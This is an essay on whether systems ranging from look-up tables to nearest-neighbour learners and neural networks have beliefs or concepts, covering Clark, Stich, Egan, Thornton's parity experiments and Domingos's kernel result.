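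Someone who holds the behaviour-only view without Dennett's amendment can also accept that the table has beliefs, because the intentional stance works on it. If the robot version has seen Ana put milk in the fridge and you ask it for some, you can predict that it will go to the fridge, which you could never do by searching the tape yourself. But anyone who accepts this must also say that the robot would believe the milk is there even if a cosmic accident had written the tape, and that the belief is nothing more than what the robot would do next.

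## Andy Clark's change of mind

Andy Clark was replying to an argument that nobody has beliefs if the brain works like certain neural networks. He defended ordinary talk of belief on largely behavioural grounds, but was unwilling to call a robot that runs on a look-up table a believer. He set out his position in *Microcognition* (1989), argued for it in papers of 1990 and 1991, and returned to it in chapter 10 of *Associative Engines* (1993), where he required more of a believer than the right behaviour. He seems to have added to his view rather than abandoned it, though the additions fit awkwardly with the rest. He had already published two extra requirements in 1991, and *Dealing in Futures*, a paper from about the time of the second book, cites *Microcognition* for the view he was still developing.

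### The argument from superposed memories

Folk psychology is our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Some philosophers treat it as a theory, which could turn out to be false. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist, just as witches do not. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that eliminativism is true if a certain kind of neural network gives the right account of human memory. They take no position on whether it does.

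They begin with three assumptions that they think everybody makes about beliefs. The first is that we can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is that we can generalise about people by what they believe, as when we say that people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is one. The third is that beliefs cause actions and further beliefs.

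Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We normally assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used, even if either belief alone could have led him to the same conclusion.

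Many older models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. One can delete a node without changing the others, and check whether a particular search reached it. Ramsey and colleagues describe a different kind of network, whose units pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, or weights. The weights together store what the network has learned, but no single weight stands for anything in particular. Ramsey and colleagues also suppose that the network's designers offer it as an account of thinking itself, not just of the hardware that runs a more familiar system of symbols.

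A toy network with four weights illustrates the difficulty. Each sentence has a code of four numbers, each either 1 or −1. The network tests a sentence by multiplying each number in its code by the matching weight and adding the results. A total well above zero counts as "true". The weights start at zero, and the network stores a sentence by adding its code to them. After it has stored the first three sentences below, the weights are 3, 1, 1 and −1.

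| Sentence | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel is closed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4 |
| The train is out of service | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| The butler owns a car | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 4 |
| The cook is asleep (not stored) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

The network recognises all three stored sentences through superposed storage, which means that all four weights contribute to every answer and none belongs to a single sentence.

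Ramsey and colleagues built a larger example, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units in between and one output unit. The first eight inputs coded an animal and the last eight a feature. They trained the network on sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It then gave the right answers for two new sentences, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", so it was doing more than looking up sixteen stored answers.

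Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and the researchers could not match the differences to the new sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no network property common to both that could be used to state a law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

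They argue that if Clouseau's memory works like this, it makes no sense to ask whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train led to his conclusion, since the whole network produced it. Nothing in his head would then do what we think beliefs do. They conclude that beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat.

### Does scattered storage rule out separate beliefs?

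Some critics objected that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and one could identify the belief with this pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern would last longer, but they see no way to say that one such disposition played a part in an inference while another did not, because the same weights underlie both.

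They concede that a network might store sentences separately in some way that nobody has noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. The toy network is such a case. If we subtract the code for the butler's car from its weights, they become 2, 0, 2 and 0. The totals for the hotel and the train are still 4, but the total for the car falls to 0. The network has lost that memory and no other, as Henry did, though all four weights changed. We can also say which memory was responsible for an answer. When we ask about the hotel, the stored code for the hotel contributes 4 to the total, and the other two contribute 0.

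These results depend on choosing codes that do not interfere with one another, and a network with hidden units can rarely be divided so neatly into separate beliefs. Still, the results show that scattered storage does not by itself prevent a system from gaining or losing beliefs one at a time. Egan (1995) makes the same point in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, citing a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation.

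Egan's main objection is that Ramsey and colleagues assume, without argument, that a cause must be a separate part. They need this assumption to infer that a belief can have no effects of its own if no separate part of the network represents it. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, even though its complicated chemical structure may not be a unit of any interest to biochemists. Likewise, Clouseau's belief about the hotel could cause his conclusion even if it consisted of scattered weights that no theory of networks would group together.

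This seems to be the best reply to the argument, because it keeps the ordinary assumption that beliefs are causes. Clark gave up more.

### Concepts as bundles of skills

Stephen Stich, one of the three authors Clark was answering, reviewed *Associative Engines* in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), which quotes chapter 10 with page references. Stich divides Clark's answer into two stages. He says that in the first, Clark "goes behaviorist", or at least claims that ordinary people are behaviourists.

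Clark claimed that when we say someone grasps a concept, we credit her with an overall skill, which may depend on "computationally disunified subskills" (p. 203). Ana can recognise a carton of milk, smell when milk has gone off, order it in a café and work out how much to buy. We say she has the concept of milk because she can do such things, and we would still say so if we learned that each ability uses a different part of her brain. Clark was also answering the philosopher Martin Davies, who thought that grasping a concept requires a common mechanism behind its uses. For belief, Clark borrowed Dennett's formula that anything reliably predictable from the intentional stance is a believer, whatever is inside it. If ordinary people make no claim about what is inside believers, no discovery about networks can refute them.

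In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues for the same position against the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who expected neuroscience to show that folk psychology is badly mistaken. Paul Churchland had described a network that tells underwater mines from rocks. Clark accepts that this network is too limited to really believe that something is a mine. But he points out that we would say the same of a program that used sentences and could only sort signals into mines and rocks, so the network's lack of inner sentences is not what disqualifies it. If a machine could also talk about mines, avoid them and recognise them in other ways, Clark would say that it knows about mines, even if many small networks shared the work and none of them dealt with mines as such. Something like this may be true of us, since brain damage can remove very specific abilities and leave closely related ones intact.

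Churchland had complained that folk psychology gives only a shallow account of what goes on inside us. Clark compares this with complaining that a thermometer does not identify the patient's illness. If your friend believes that a ten o'clock film starts at eleven, you can predict that she will be late without knowing how her brain stores the time. Clark adds that the whole person in her surroundings, rather than any part of her brain, may carry the belief.

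Green (1994), a psychologist who also reviewed *Associative Engines*, reports another of Clark's comparisons. "The match lit because it was struck" does not describe the chemistry of combustion, but it implies that the match would not have lit if it had not been struck. On Clark's account, explanations by belief work the same way. Green remarks that this sounds like Gilbert Ryle, who in the 1940s explained much of our talk about the mind as talk about what people tend to do. Green says that Clark admits the resemblance.

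### What changed, and when

Clark describes *Microcognition* similarly when he looks back on it in *Dealing in Futures*. He cites the book for the claims that folk psychology offers a different kind of information from brain science, and that folk psychology never set out to explain learning, so Churchland could not fault it for failing to. Someone can hold both claims and still think that a believer needs more than the right behaviour, so the later conditions do not contradict them.

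Clark had already proposed the conditions by 1991, before his 1993 book. He published *Radical Ascent* that year, and Stich replied in the same volume with *Do True Believers Exist?*. Stich quotes Clark as saying that a true believer must at least grasp the concepts we use to describe her beliefs, and must "enjoy a conscious mental life".

Clark's view of causes seems to have changed more. In 1991, as Stich reads him, he agreed that we must be able to say which beliefs caused an action, but denied that we need to find them in the network. He thought we could instead ask what would have happened without them. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. You would not have dialled if you had not believed there had been a crash, but you would still have dialled if you had not believed that cats have fur. So only the first belief caused the call. Clark called this "dog-legged realism", because we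 first establish that someone is a fit candidate for having beliefs and only then turn the corner to ask which beliefs caused the action.

Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train led to his conclusion, while his belief about the hotel played no part. If he had lacked the belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. This is a serious problem, since people often have more than one sufficient reason for what they think or do.

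By 1993 Clark no longer insisted that beliefs are causes in this sense. On page 211 of *Associative Engines*, he rejects the idea that folk psychology is committed to beliefs and desires being "straightforwardly causally potent". He still relied on what would have happened otherwise, as the example of the match shows, so the main change may be that he was less willing to call this causation. The change still moved him further from the structure view, though his added conditions seem to move him towards it. Neither Stich nor Green reports that he retracted an earlier view about behaviour, and Green says the added conditions come "almost as an afterthought".

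### Normative depth and conscious experience

According to Stich's review, Clark added the conditions in chapter 10 because of two familiar objections to Dennett. One involves a robot controlled by a huge look-up table, like Block's. The other, a variant of Peacocke's case, involves a human-looking body controlled from far away by a group of Martians. Dennett's formula seems to make both believers, which Clark did not want to accept.

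The first condition, normative depth (p. 216), requires that anyone who grasps a concept be able to judge that she misapplied it earlier. Suppose a girl sees a fox in the garden and calls it a dog. A week later she sees a picture of a fox and says the animal in the garden wasn't a dog after all. She has changed how she uses the word and also judged that her earlier use was wrong.

Network A did only the first of these. If it gave too high an output for "Fish have legs" early in training, the training procedure compared the output with the correct answer and adjusted the weights, after which the network gave a low output. But the comparison took place outside the network, which kept no record of its earlier answer and had no way to represent that answer as wrong.

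To judge that she made a mistake, the girl needs some idea of a mistake. If that idea is also a concept, she must be able to judge that she has misapplied it. This need not lead to an endless series of concepts, because she can use her concept of a mistake to correct her own judgements about mistakes. But the requirement means that nobody could have just one concept, such as *dog*, and acquire the idea of a mistake later. By this standard, a toddler who reliably picks out dogs but has never thought about being wrong would not yet grasp what a dog is.

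The second condition, on page 217, is that a being that grasps a concept must be capable of some conscious experience involving it. Clark finds the alternative "conceptually impossible". If you grasp the concept of a dog, you must at least sometimes be able to have experiences that involve it, such as seeing an animal as a dog or picturing one. Clark allows that you may use the concept unconsciously most of the time. Stich was surprised to see anyone combine Dennett's views with those of John Searle, who is known for tying thought to consciousness.

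### Are these conditions about structure?

Clark describes normative depth as a capacity that concerns what a being can judge, so any mechanism that gave a being this capacity would be enough. This makes the criterion poorly suited to excluding the look-up table, whose apologies are written in advance. If producing the right words at the right time is enough for judging, the table has normative depth.

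Clark could reply that the table only prints a sentence and does not judge anything. But then he needs an account of judging, and he can't use Dennett's, because someone who takes the intentional stance towards the robot will describe it as having judged that it was wrong. So the requirement presupposes the distinction between real and apparent thought that he needed it to draw. It works better for simple systems such as a thermostat and Network A, which it excludes without a theory of judging because they can't even appear to correct themselves.

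Consciousness is different, because a system could lack it however it behaved. Requiring consciousness correctly excludes bodies remotely controlled by Martians, since only the Martians have experiences. It also allows that a person whose living brain controls her body by radio has beliefs, since she would still have experiences of dogs. To exclude the look-up table, Clark has to assume that it is not conscious. Most people would agree, but probably because so little happens inside the table, which is also why they deny that it thinks. If consciousness depends on inner organisation, the condition would make structure matter indirectly. But it leaves open what that organisation is, and whether consciousness requires any.

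In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark gives a reason that does concern structure. Churchland had objected that Clark's sort of defence could save any theory. If folk psychology only has to get behaviour roughly right, one could defend alchemy by saying that it only had to get a few visible results right. Clark answers that folk psychology does make some assumptions about what is inside us, for example that people sometimes act on stored information about earlier experiences. He writes that if he turned out to be a giant look-up table, no stored trace of an earlier experience could have caused what he did, and we might reasonably decide that he had no beliefs. On this account, structure has a constitutive role, because the table would not count as having beliefs even if nobody could tell from its behaviour.

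The argument needs some repair. A table that covers every possible sequence of inputs has to keep track of the sequence so far, or it could not find the next output. If the robot saw Ana put milk in the fridge this morning, that event helped determine its current place in the table, which determines what it does now. So the experience left a trace that has effects. Clark might require a separate trace for each experience, so that we could distinguish the effect of seeing the milk from the effect of everything else that happened today. But superposed networks may not have separate traces either, and he was trying to show that people could have beliefs even if they were such networks.

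It is better to distinguish the table from the network by what a trace does. When Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on sentences about dogs and cats, the changes in its weights also led it to the right answer about cats' legs, which nobody had given it. In the table, somebody or some accident had to supply every consequence of seeing the milk in advance, and the robot's experience only selects among them. If Clark's condition is that a system must work out its response from what it has retained, it excludes the table but allows networks to qualify, without requiring inner sentences or a separate part for each belief. This goes further than Clark did, and he called the table example unimportant. He only wanted to show that some inner evidence would count against belief, and he regarded look-up tables and radio-controlled puppets as philosophers' inventions that no working scientist proposes.

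Egan offers a simpler condition for excluding the remotely controlled body. She argues that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour but have no view about what those causes are made of. She therefore requires autonomy, meaning that no outside agent is manipulating the subject's movements and speech. If a hypnotist makes someone kill, a court is likely to hold the hypnotist responsible, because the killing did not result from that person's own beliefs and desires. Autonomy excludes the body that Martians control without requiring a theory of consciousness. But it does not exclude the robot with the table, because nobody is controlling it. Egan would have to say that the robot's inner states do not play the causal roles of beliefs, and we would again have to examine how it works.

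### Stich's cat

Stich thought that the second stage of Clark's answer had "little to recommend it". He was not sure what it takes to judge that one has misapplied a concept, but he was fairly sure his cat could not do it. If Clark was right, ordinary people must think that the cat has no concepts or beliefs. Stich reported that many members of his family would vigorously disagree.

This is a strong objection. A cat that finds its bowl empty will look in the kitchen, and we can predict this by saying that it wants food and thinks there may be some there. If it finds none, it looks elsewhere, but nothing suggests that it sees its earlier view as a mistake. Clark's requirement therefore groups the cat with the thermostat, though we learn far more by taking the intentional stance towards cats than towards thermostats. The idea of acting on stored traces gives a more plausible result, since a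 cat goes to the cupboard because it has found food there before.

Clark could also have said that cats have beliefs but no concepts, if he had given up his 1991 condition that believers must grasp the concepts we use to describe their beliefs. In *Belief, opinion and consciousness*, he argues that two easy accounts of how we differ from animals make a crucial error. One is Dennett's suggestion that words merely give our thoughts an artificial precision, and the other is the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's suggestion that people sometimes use a special device for dealing with public symbols. Clark therefore thought the difference between human and animal minds needed a better explanation, but this does not answer the objection about the cat.

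Stich also questioned how he or Clark could know what ordinary people think. Psychologists had found that people's everyday beliefs about how objects move are often surprising, and that people can't discover these beliefs by reflection. He saw no reason to expect folk psychology to be easier to describe, and said that philosophers should stop making pronouncements about it. He admitted that he was as guilty of this as Clark.

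Egan's paper, published the following year, draws on some of the evidence that Stich had asked for. Developmental psychologists found that by the age of six or seven, children can competently explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, and Egan knows of no evidence that children that age have any view about how the mind is built. This supports Clark's claim that folk psychology includes no claims about mechanisms. Social psychologists found that adults explain success and failure by citing people's beliefs and fears as causes, which counts against Clark's claim on page 211 that folk psychology need not treat beliefs as straightforward causes. None of this evidence concerns whether people expect a believer to recognise her own mistakes.

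What people expect may not matter very much. Stich announced his own change of mind in 1991, more plainly than Clark ever seems to have done. He wrote that until recently he had assumed one could argue for eliminativism by showing that folk psychology is mistaken. But a theory can be wrong about things that exist. Ancient astronomers were wrong about the planets, and nobody concludes that there were no planets. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had hoped that a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word stand for something, would distinguish planets from cases like phlogiston, a substance chemists no longer believe in. Stich now thought that no theory was correct for such cases, and that "beliefs do not exist" was probably neither true nor false. If he was right, even a survey showing that everyone accepts normative depth would not settle whether his cat has beliefs, because everyone could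 be wrong about what beliefs require.

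## A learner that only compares new cases with stored examples

Block's table can only return what somebody put in it. A slightly better machine, the nearest-neighbour classifier, also keeps a list, but when a new case is missing from the list, it finds the most similar stored case and uses that answer. This is the simplest kind of example-based learning. It meets the condition proposed above to repair Clark's argument, because it works out its response from what it has retained, but it is much less clear that it understands anything.

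### Store, measure, copy

Suppose the learner has to tell whether milk is still good. For each of five cartons, it has stored how many days the carton had been open, the temperature of the fridge, and whether the milk was still good. A new carton has been open for four days at 5 °C. To measure its distance from a stored carton, the learner squares the difference in days and the difference in temperature, adds the squares, and takes the square root.

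| Days open | Fridge (°C) | Milk | Distance from the new carton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | fresh | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | fresh | 2.2 |
| 9 | 6 | sour | 5.1 |
| 8 | 9 | sour | 5.7 |
| 4 | 12 | sour | 7.0 |

The learner copies the label of the nearest carton and answers "fresh". It could also take a vote among several nearby cartons, and the three nearest would give two votes for fresh and one for sour. The designer chooses how many cartons to count, a number usually called *k*.

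A table with these five entries would have no answer for the new carton, while the learner has one for any pair of numbers. But the learner's answers depend on how the designer describes the cases. If we measure time in hours instead of days, the first carton is 24 units away and the last is still only 7, so the learner copies the last carton and outputs "sour", even though the milk is the same.

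*Memory-Based Learning* applies the method to language. The system stores patterns of features with their correct outputs, and gives a new pattern the output most common among its neighbours. It extracts no grammatical rules. If it seems to follow one, that is because the stored examples are regular and the similarity measure suits them.

### Counting word sequences

A related method predicts the next word of a text by counting. It looks for earlier occurrences of the words just before the gap and checks what followed them:

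> P(word, given the context) = (occurrences of the context followed by the word) ÷ (occurrences of the context)

Suppose the stored text consists of "Ana wants milk", "Ben wants coffee" and "Dev wants coffee", and the learner has to continue "Carla wants". That sequence never occurs in the stored text, so the learner backs off, which means that it drops the earliest word and tries again. Without "Carla", it has only "wants" to match. "Wants" occurs three times, twice before "coffee", so the learner gives "coffee" a probability of two thirds.

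Older systems of this kind rarely looked at more than five words at a time, because the tables of counts become enormous. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by keeping the text itself, with an index that sorts every position by the text that follows it, so that all occurrences of a given sequence are next to one another. The index covers five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one test, a version with 360 billion tokens, filtered to remove documents that overlapped too much with the test material, correctly predicted 47 per cent of the next tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29 per cent when using sequences of five tokens. When at least the fifteen preceding tokens had occurred together in the stored text, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time.

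Liu and colleagues found that the counts are good at completing a name that has already begun, such as Trinity College, but not very good at recalling a fact that requires starting the right name. Mixing the counts with the predictions of Llama-2, a family of neural language models from 2023, reduced the largest model's perplexity from 4.65 to 3.95. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A smaller Llama-2 with the counts scored 4.42, better than the largest one without them. But when the researchers used the mixture to write text, the counts sometimes produced a completely irrelevant token and the text went off topic, so they did not consider it ready to replace neural models.

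*Memory-based Language Models* (van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, 2025) describes OLIFANT, a language model that uses fast approximations of nearest-neighbour classification instead of a neural network and runs on ordinary processors. The paper compares it with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, neural models that were several years old by then, and reports that OLIFANT memorises strongly and that its accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of training text. An earlier project page, *WOPR*, acknowledges that such models perform worse than current Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, though the developers had not trained theirs on much more than about 100 million words.

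### Three neighbours, all wrong

Similarity can also mislead the learner. For example, the eight strings of three bits (each a 0 or a 1) can be labelled odd or even by their number of ones. If the learner has stored every string except 111, which is odd, the nearest stored strings are 110, 101 and 011, each one bit away. All three are even, so the learner wrongly labels 111 "even" whichever one it copies.

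Letting more stored examples vote doesn't help. The three strings two bits away are odd, which makes a tie, and then 000 breaks the tie in favour of "even". The learner is wrong whichever string is held out, because changing one bit always switches a string between odd and even. This makes it worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

Thornton (1995) explains why in *Parity*. The complete set is statistically neutral. Of the four strings that begin with 1, two are odd and two are even, and the same is true for every other bit, so no single bit helps the learner predict the answer. With 111 removed, two of the three remaining strings that begin with 1 are even. A learner that relies on such correlations will therefore predict that 111 is even, when it is odd.

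With Clark and Thornton (1997), in *Trading spaces*, this became a general distinction between two sorts of regularity. A type-1 regularity shows up in the statistics of the data as they are. In the milk example, cartons that have been open longer are more often sour. A type-2 regularity shows up only after a systematic recoding of the data. Parity is type-2, and a modest recoding is enough to reveal it. Replace the first two bits with the answer to one question, whether they differ, and keep the third bit:

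| String | Do the first two bits differ? | Third bit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | 0 | even |
| 110 | no | 0 | even |
| 001 | no | 1 | odd |
| 111 | no | 1 | odd |
| 010 | yes | 0 | odd |
| 100 | yes | 0 | odd |
| 011 | yes | 1 | even |
| 101 | yes | 1 | even |

Every string now has a twin with the same description and the same label. If we hold out 111, the learner finds 001 at distance zero and answers "odd". It will also be right about any other string we hold out. The learner works as before, so the improvement comes from the choice of question. That choice isn't trivial. Replacing each string with its number of ones would fail for 111, though it sounds more promising. The nearest stored number to 3 is 2, so the learner would answer "even" again.

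### Thornton's experiments

To show that parity is more than a mathematician's trick, Thornton constructed a problem with the same statistics out of ordinary words. It has sixteen statements about what people and computers consume or dislike, such as "person consumes heat" (yes), "computer consumes heat" (no) and "person dislikes silicon" (yes). He trained a program called ID3 on twelve of them. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions about single features, by always picking the question that best separates yes from no. It got the remaining four statements wrong.

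The nearest-neighbour method does no better on the same split. The correct label for "Person dislikes moisture" is no, but three of the four stored statements that differ from it by one word are labelled yes, so the method answers yes. It gets the other three held-out statements wrong by the same three-to-one vote. When ID3 received all sixteen statements, it needed a separate branch for each, and Thornton called the result a look-up table that "captures no generalisations whatsoever".

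Thornton also tested neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The networks had between 3 and 80 hidden units and were trained on fifteen of the sixteen strings of four bits. For each size, he used only runs in which the network had learned those fifteen almost perfectly, and collected twenty of them. The error on the sixteenth string was high for every size and tended to be much worse than chance. On this task, the networks seem to have relied on the same misleading correlations as a learner that copies the answers of the most similar stored examples.

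The networks succeeded on the problem about people and computers once Thornton changed the coding. With a separate input for each word, a network with only two hidden units reliably got a single held-out statement right. The same change did not help with parity.

### Was the test fair?

Damper (1998), in *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem*, denied that such failures reveal anything about backpropagation or about learning in general. He argued that different learning methods fail in different places. He has a point, since seven labelled strings are compatible with either label for the eighth. If the experimenter's rule had been "odd number of ones, except that 111 counts as even", the nearest-neighbour learner would have labelled 111 correctly, unlike a learner that had discovered parity.

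Many other methods also fail to learn parity, especially if the learner isn't told which bits count. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this with a treasure hunt guided by a box that says "warmer" or "colder", where the hint is correct with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and random otherwise. Improving step by step is hopeless when each step provides so little information.

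Thornton and Clark (1998) replied in *Reading the generalizer's mind* that Damper's arguments allow a different conclusion from his. Both sides can be partly right about what the learner grasps. A wrong answer about 111 does not prove that the learner reasons badly. But a person who looks at the other seven strings may notice that changing one bit always changes the label. The nearest-neighbour learner cannot use this pattern, because it compares the new string with each stored one and never compares the stored ones with each other.

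Chater (1997), in *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, criticised the distinction itself, arguing that its definitions include many functions that no computer could calculate and exclude trivial ones, such as returning the input unchanged. He also thought that the two classes appear to cover the same problems, in which case nobody should use them to classify problems once and for all. His objection does not undermine the parity example, which needs only the weaker claim that, under a given coding, some regularities make neighbours alike and others do not.

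### Can it recombine what it has stored?

Thornton's complaint is about learning, and he does not connect it with Evans or with belief, so the following argument that a purely example-based learner fails the generality test is a reconstruction. Suppose the learner has all sixteen drawings from the section on look-up tables except Ana asleep. When someone requests that drawing, the learner finds the six requests that share a word with it and copies one of their drawings, perhaps Ana running or Ben asleep. It always produces a drawing, but it cannot produce Ana asleep, because it copies whole drawings and cannot recombine their parts.

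The word counter has the same problem. If we add "Carla hates coffee" to its text and prompt it again with "Carla wants", the longest ending of the prompt that it can match is still "wants", so it still ranks "coffee" highest. It has stored information about Carla and about wanting but cannot combine the two.

This verdict seems right to me for these particular learners, even on the behavioural reading, which the complete look-up table passed. But a small change reverses it. If the learner chooses the head and body of each drawing separately, it can copy the head from a drawing whose request names Ana and the body from one whose request mentions sleep. It will then draw Ana asleep, though it still works only from examples. Arguably it also passes on the structural reading, like the machine with eight parts and a rule. The learner needed the drawings to be divided into parts, and the designer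 supplied that division.

### Can it find its own mistakes?

The learner easily meets the weak form of the normative test because it can be wrong about 111. But, as with the thermostat beside the hot lamp, nothing in the learner determines whether its answer, "even", is a mistake about parity or a correct report of what the nearest strings are like.

The strong form is harder to meet. If we supply the right label, the learner adds 111 to its store and answers correctly next time. But like Network A, it keeps no record of its earlier answer, so it can't judge that answer to be wrong. The correction also doesn't teach it about parity. With four-bit strings, for example, adding the correct entry "1111 is even" adds a vote for the wrong answer that 1110 is even.

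A learner could do better by testing itself. Statisticians often check a method by hiding one stored case, predicting it from the rest and comparing the prediction with the stored label. If the learner did this with its seven strings, it would find that it got all seven wrong. It could then switch to predicting the opposite of the label that a string's neighbours have, and it would get 111 right. Unlike Block's table with its prewritten apologies, this machine compares its answers with a standard and changes what it does next in response. It still falls short of Clark's normative depth, since it has no general concept of a mistake that it could apply elsewhere. But it no longer only compares new cases with stored ones, because it also keeps track of how well those comparisons work.

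### Better measures of similarity

A defender of example-based learning can reply that all these failures come from crude features. Nearest-neighbour rules can express parity. DiCicco, Podolskii and Reichman, in *Nearest Neighbor Complexity and Boolean Circuits*, study rules whose reference points, or anchors, need not be observed examples. For three bits, four anchors are enough: (0, 0, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) with the label even, and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (1, 1, 1) with the label odd. The string 110 is nearest to (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), and 111 is nearest to (1, 1, 1). The nearest anchor gives the correct label for all eight strings, but someone who knows the rule has to place the anchors.

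A neural network can also supply the features. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) took a trained language model and stored its internal representation of the context at each position in a text, together with the next word. To predict a new word, they found the stored contexts with the most similar representations and mixed the words that followed them into the network's prediction. Without further training, this lowered perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles by 2.9 points to 15.79, a record at the time. According to Liu and colleagues, adding ordinary word-sequence counts to the network did not help much, though they later got large gains from counts by using far more text. So with a modest store, performance depended greatly on whether the system compared contexts by their words or by the network's representation of them.

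Such a store is large, but unlike Block's table, it can be built. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) gives its size as about 200 gigabytes for a text of 100 million tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues found it particularly useful for rare patterns such as facts. However, *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that a word has only as many entries in the store as it has occurrences in the text, so the search can find few examples of a rare word.

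Even with good features, these models were not fully general. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested them on a range of tasks. The models did very well when they only had to recognise a pattern in the input, but struggled when they had to combine several pieces of information to reach a new conclusion. They still failed at this when retrieval was perfect. This may be because the stored passages need not contain the conclusion. For example, one passage might say who wrote a novel and another where that writer was born, without either linking the novel to the birthplace. The models also use a neural network, which may explain some of the failures, but the result suggests that finding the right examples is a different ability from combining them.

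The defender's other reply draws on exemplar theories in psychology, which hold that people classify things partly by comparing them with remembered instances, and do not always consult a definition or a rule. You may recognise a robin because it looks like robins you have seen. If these theories are even partly right, comparing with examples cannot by itself disqualify a system from having concepts, or people would have fewer concepts than we think. But the theories are mainly about how people sort things. Someone who has never seen a robin wearing a hat can still think of one, and remembered robins alone do not explain that. Human concepts probably involve both memories of examples and some way of taking those memories apart.

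### Are neural networks similarity methods in disguise?

Networks and example-based learners may differ less than they seem to. The toy network in the section on Clark added up the codes of its three stored sentences, so one could throw away its weights, keep the codes, and still get every total by comparing a new sentence's code with each of them.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended this idea to networks in general. Gradient descent is the usual procedure of changing the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A kernel machine gives its answer by comparing the new case *x* with every training case:

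> output for *x* = *b* + *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *a*ₘ*K*(*x*, *x*ₘ)

Here *K*, the kernel, measures how similar two cases are, and each *a* is the weight of one training case. At each training step, every training case shifts the network's weights. This also changes the network's output for *x*, and changes it more if the outputs for the two cases depend on the same weights in the same way. The final output is the untrained network's output, *b*, plus the total contribution of each training case over the whole of training. Domingos calls the accumulated measure of shared dependence the path kernel. The result holds for any number of layers, and is approximate because real training takes steps of a finite size.

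A trained network computes its answer from its weights, without using its training examples. Under the theorem, it gives the same outputs as the kernel machine by a different method, which makes the two weakly equivalent in Berkeley's terms. The network also only loosely resembles an ordinary kernel machine. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of the theorem, explains that designers usually choose the kernel in advance, and that with a common choice the closest examples determine the answer. The path kernel instead results from training, and calculating it requires the whole history of the weights. Domingos's *a*'s are averages weighted by the kernel, so they can also change with the new case.

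The theorem is a stronger objection to the idea that comparing new cases with examples disqualifies a learner. A network that had learned the parity rule and one that had only memorised seven strings would both be approximate kernel machines if they had been trained by gradient descent. They would differ in which strings their kernels treat as similar.

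## Small neural networks and the charge that they lack structure

The nearest-neighbour learner could label 111 correctly only after someone had replaced the first two bits with a value showing whether they differ. A neural network can make this kind of replacement itself, in a layer of units between input and output. When such networks became popular in the 1980s, philosophers began to argue about whether anything in that layer resembles the structure of a thought.

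### How a small network works

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation. Connections link the units, and each has a weight, which may be negative. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection and adding up the results. It then usually adjusts the total, for instance by setting it to zero if it is below a threshold. Input units hold the question, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie in between.

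A neural network with two hidden units can compute whether two bits differ. Suppose every connection from the inputs has a weight of 1, so that both hidden units receive the sum of the bits. One hidden unit, called Either, switches on if the sum is at least 1. The other, called Both, switches on only if the sum is 2. Either connects to the output with weight 1, and Both connects to it with weight −1.

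| Bits | Sum | Either | Both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single threshold unit connected directly to the bits could not do this. It must stay off when both bits are 0, so its threshold must be above zero. Each bit alone must push it over that threshold, but then both bits together would push it further over, and it would wrongly switch on for 1, 1.

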